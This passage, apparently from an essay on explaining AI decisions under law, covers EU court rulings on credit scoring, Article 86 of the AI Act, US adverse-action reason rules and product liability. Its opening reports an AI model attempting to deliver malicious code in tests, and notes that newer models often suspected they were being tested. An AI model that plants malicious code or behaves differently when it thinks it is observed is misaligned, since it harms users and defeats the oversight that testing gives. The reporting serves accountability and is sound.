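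Replaying is also less reliable for agents because, unlike credit models, they can sometimes tell a test from a real case. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised too often that its surroundings were simulated. In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and the experiment could not establish whether they behave better in general or only when they think they are being tested.

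People still answered for the incident. AISI could account for the open internet connection and the disabled filters without understanding the neural network. It published its findings, tightened the security of its tests and gave the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

### What the EU's highest court counts as an explanation

No law yet sets out how to explain an agent's conduct in this depth. The most developed rules concern credit, and the leading European cases arise under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

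In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide who owes this information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, make the decisions. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

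The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA and the lender could each have pointed to the other, and the applicant would have got no explanation. The ruling solved this problem of many hands, which would have arisen whatever kind of model SCHUFA used. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score made up of points for twelve criteria, which consumers can check themselves.

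In February 2025, the court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer won an order for more information, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied little and the authority responsible for enforcing the order declined to act.

The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The bank that showed Lucie all 150,000 of its network's connections would therefore have failed to comply, as would a bank that printed a decision tree with thousands of questions. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which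 then weighs the two sides' interests.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have led to a different result. A company can find this out for any model by changing the data and running the model again, but it has to test combinations of changes as well as single ones. The loan applicant with none of the three merits needs two changes to win approval, so a bank that varied one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

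The bank can instead vary several facts together. Thirty facts make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, which a computer can easily try. Finding the smallest change that reverses a network's decision can still be impractically hard, as the complexity results showed, but the court did not ask for the smallest change. An accurate statement such as "with a steady income and low debt, you would have been approved" would be useful to the applicant even if a smaller change would also have led to approval.

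### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that are essentially automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output, as the judge did with Loomis. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, not its developer, has to provide them. The right applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness.

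It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right in December 2026. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that amendments passed in July did not change that date. But the amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed provisions include the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86.

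A refused applicant could therefore argue that the right has existed since August, and a bank could reply that no system will legally count as high-risk for another year. The text supports both readings. The postponement also covers developers' duty to supply instructions that help users interpret a system's output, so a bank that bought its model might lack the information to answer the applicant well.

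Older systems may stay exempt for longer. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank could install a credit model in November 2027, leave it unchanged and perhaps never owe an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

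The Act's right to an explanation extends beyond people affected by neural networks. The July amendments list AI technologies, and the regulation gives symbolic AI and expert systems their own category. But the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That would almost certainly exclude Robodebt's division by 26, so people affected by the most damaging scheme described here would not have had a right to an explanation under the Act.

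### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses an application to state its specific reasons, either in the refusal or when the applicant asks. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and bars vague ones, such as that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

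The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can find its reasons for denying credit. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Debt | 10 | 25 | 15 |
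| Payment record | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Years at current address | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 102 | 30 |

The lender would name debt and the payment record as the principal reasons. It need not explain why a factor counts against people or how much weight it has. But it cannot omit a principal reason just because the reason looks strange, as the age of the applicant's car might in the commentary's example. If Lucie's taste in French film had been a principal reason for her refusal, a US lender would have had to tell her so.

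A neural network has no separate points for debt or income, so a lender that uses one needs a substitute for them. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, and SHAP values are an obvious candidate because they also divide a score among the facts about an applicant. But SHAP values depend on which other applicants the lender uses for comparison.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Not understanding its own model is no defence. Lenders that relied on post hoc explanations had to be able to validate them, which the Bureau warned might be impossible for some models. In further guidance in 2023, the Bureau told lenders not to pick the closest reason from a standard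 form if it was not the real one.

The Bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others. The Act and the regulation still apply, so lenders must still give the actual principal reasons. But lenders no longer have the regulator's plain statement of what this requirement means for opaque models, and those using such models now have more room to argue that an approximate explanation is good enough.

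### Injuries and the burden of proof

Someone injured by a defective product usually wants compensation more than an explanation, but may have to explain how the product failed to get compensated. Under the EU's product liability rules of 1985, the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If a neural network controls an insulin pump and a patient is injured after receiving far too much insulin, the patient may be unable to show what went wrong inside the pump.

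The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product and makes such claims easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the victim shows an obvious malfunction during normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning and says that claimants should not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

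The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. If it can't explain the overdose either, it will probably lose, so the consequences of opacity fall on the company that chose to sell an opaque device. Robodebt did the reverse, making individuals disprove a claim that the government had never properly established.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules remain in force until then and will continue to govern older products. People can claim compensation under the directive for injury, such as harm to a patient from a faulty pump, and for property damage and lost data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a borrower who was refused a loan could not use it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in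 2025.

### How much insight the law requires

The liability rules require no insight into a model, because they determine who pays when nobody can explain a failure. But under the credit rules, a lender must give the reasons that actually led to the refusal, and under EU law the principles "actually applied", so a plausible reason made up afterwards is not enough. Neither set of rules requires anyone to explain what each hidden unit contributes. The lender has to know which facts the decision depended on, and it can often find that out by experiment.

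A lender's stated reason is harder to check when its model is opaque. If the lender uses a three-question decision tree and tells an applicant that income was the reason for its decision, a regulator can confirm it in a minute. If the lender uses a large network, the regulator has to run the model again with altered data, as AISI did with Mythos 5. This requires access to the model and the applicant's file, and an applicant has neither. The right to an explanation therefore protects applicants much less when the model is opaque, unless an authority tests whether the stated reasons are true. The Austrian customer could not even get an authority to enforce an order she had already won.
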